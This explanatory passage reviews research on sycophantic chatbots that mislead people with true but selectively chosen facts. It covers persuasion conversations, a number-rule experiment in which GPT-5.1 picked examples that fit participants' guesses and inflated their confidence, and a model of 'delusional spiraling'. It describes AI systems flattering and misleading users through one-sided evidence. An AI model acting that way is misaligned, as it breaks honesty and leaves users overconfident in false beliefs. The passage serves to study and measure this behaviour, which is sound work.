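The researchers ended those experiments by telling participants who had heard the chatbot argue for the theory that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell below where it had started. Testing the disclosure and the rebuttal separately would help explain why true but selective facts mislead people. After a truthful but one-sided conversation, some participants could learn only that the chatbot had picked facts to suit its side, and others could learn only the missing facts. If belief fell in the first group, those participants had probably assumed that the selection was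 fair. The study would also need a human arguer who uses the same words as the chatbot.

Persuaders who are free to lie seldom mislead people using only true statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on 3,563 conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade someone. Judges found misleading statements in 37% of the language models' conversations and 25% of the humans'. Only 51 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones. These figures are rough because the judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

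### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, compared ways of selecting true examples. Their 557 participants had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. After each of the first two guesses, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another example.

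An example such as 8-10-12 fits both the narrow guess and the real rule. How much it should add to someone's confidence depends on how the chatbot picked it. Suppose the game uses only even numbers from 2 to 20. Eight sets go up by two, while the real rule allows 1,000 sets, counting different orders and repeated numbers. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that the rule allows,

$$\frac{p(\text{8-10-12} \mid \text{up by two})}{p(\text{8-10-12} \mid \text{any even numbers})} = \frac{1/8}{1/1000} = 125$$

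If the chatbot picks its examples at random, 8-10-12 is strong evidence for the participant's narrow guess. But if it picks only from sets that fit that guess, the chance of 8-10-12 is one in eight under either rule, so the example is no evidence for the guess. Batista and Griffiths argue that even a perfectly rational person will become too confident if she assumes random selection when the chatbot is choosing examples to match her guess.

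The average results for four of the groups were as follows.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The researchers had the chatbot choose examples that fit a guess and were also meant to satisfy the real rule. This narrow selection of valid examples made people more confident without helping them find the rule. GPT-5.1 without special instructions had much the same effect.

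Most of the gap between the first and last groups probably comes from missing information. Someone who thinks the numbers must go up by two and then sees 4-18-10 learns that she is wrong, whatever she believes about the chatbot. People who saw only examples that fitted their guess never had this chance.

A mistaken assumption about how the examples were selected better explains the rise of 9.5 points. Participants may have assumed that the examples were random, or they may have expected a helpful partner who knew their guess to show them a counterexample if it was wrong. With that expectation, they would take 8-10-12 to mean "you're right", which is much closer to an implicature. Some of the rise may also have been reasonable, since 8-10-12 rules out other possibilities, such as a rule that all the numbers must be below ten. Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so the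 two ratings did not always concern the same rule.

The same problem can arise in longer conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot that reports only true facts but always picks the one that most supports the user's opinion. In the model, this selection can be enough to strengthen a false belief. The model assumes an idealised reasoner, so it doesn't show how often real users draw such conclusions.

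Researchers could repeat the number game with the same examples but tell one group that the chatbot picked them to fit participants' guesses, another that it picked them at random, and a third that it had the rule and picked them to help. If confidence rose equally in all three groups, people were probably just counting the examples that fitted. If it rose most in the third group, they were drawing inferences from the chatbot's choice. Researchers could also describe a human partner in the same three ways to test whether people infer more from a person's choice.
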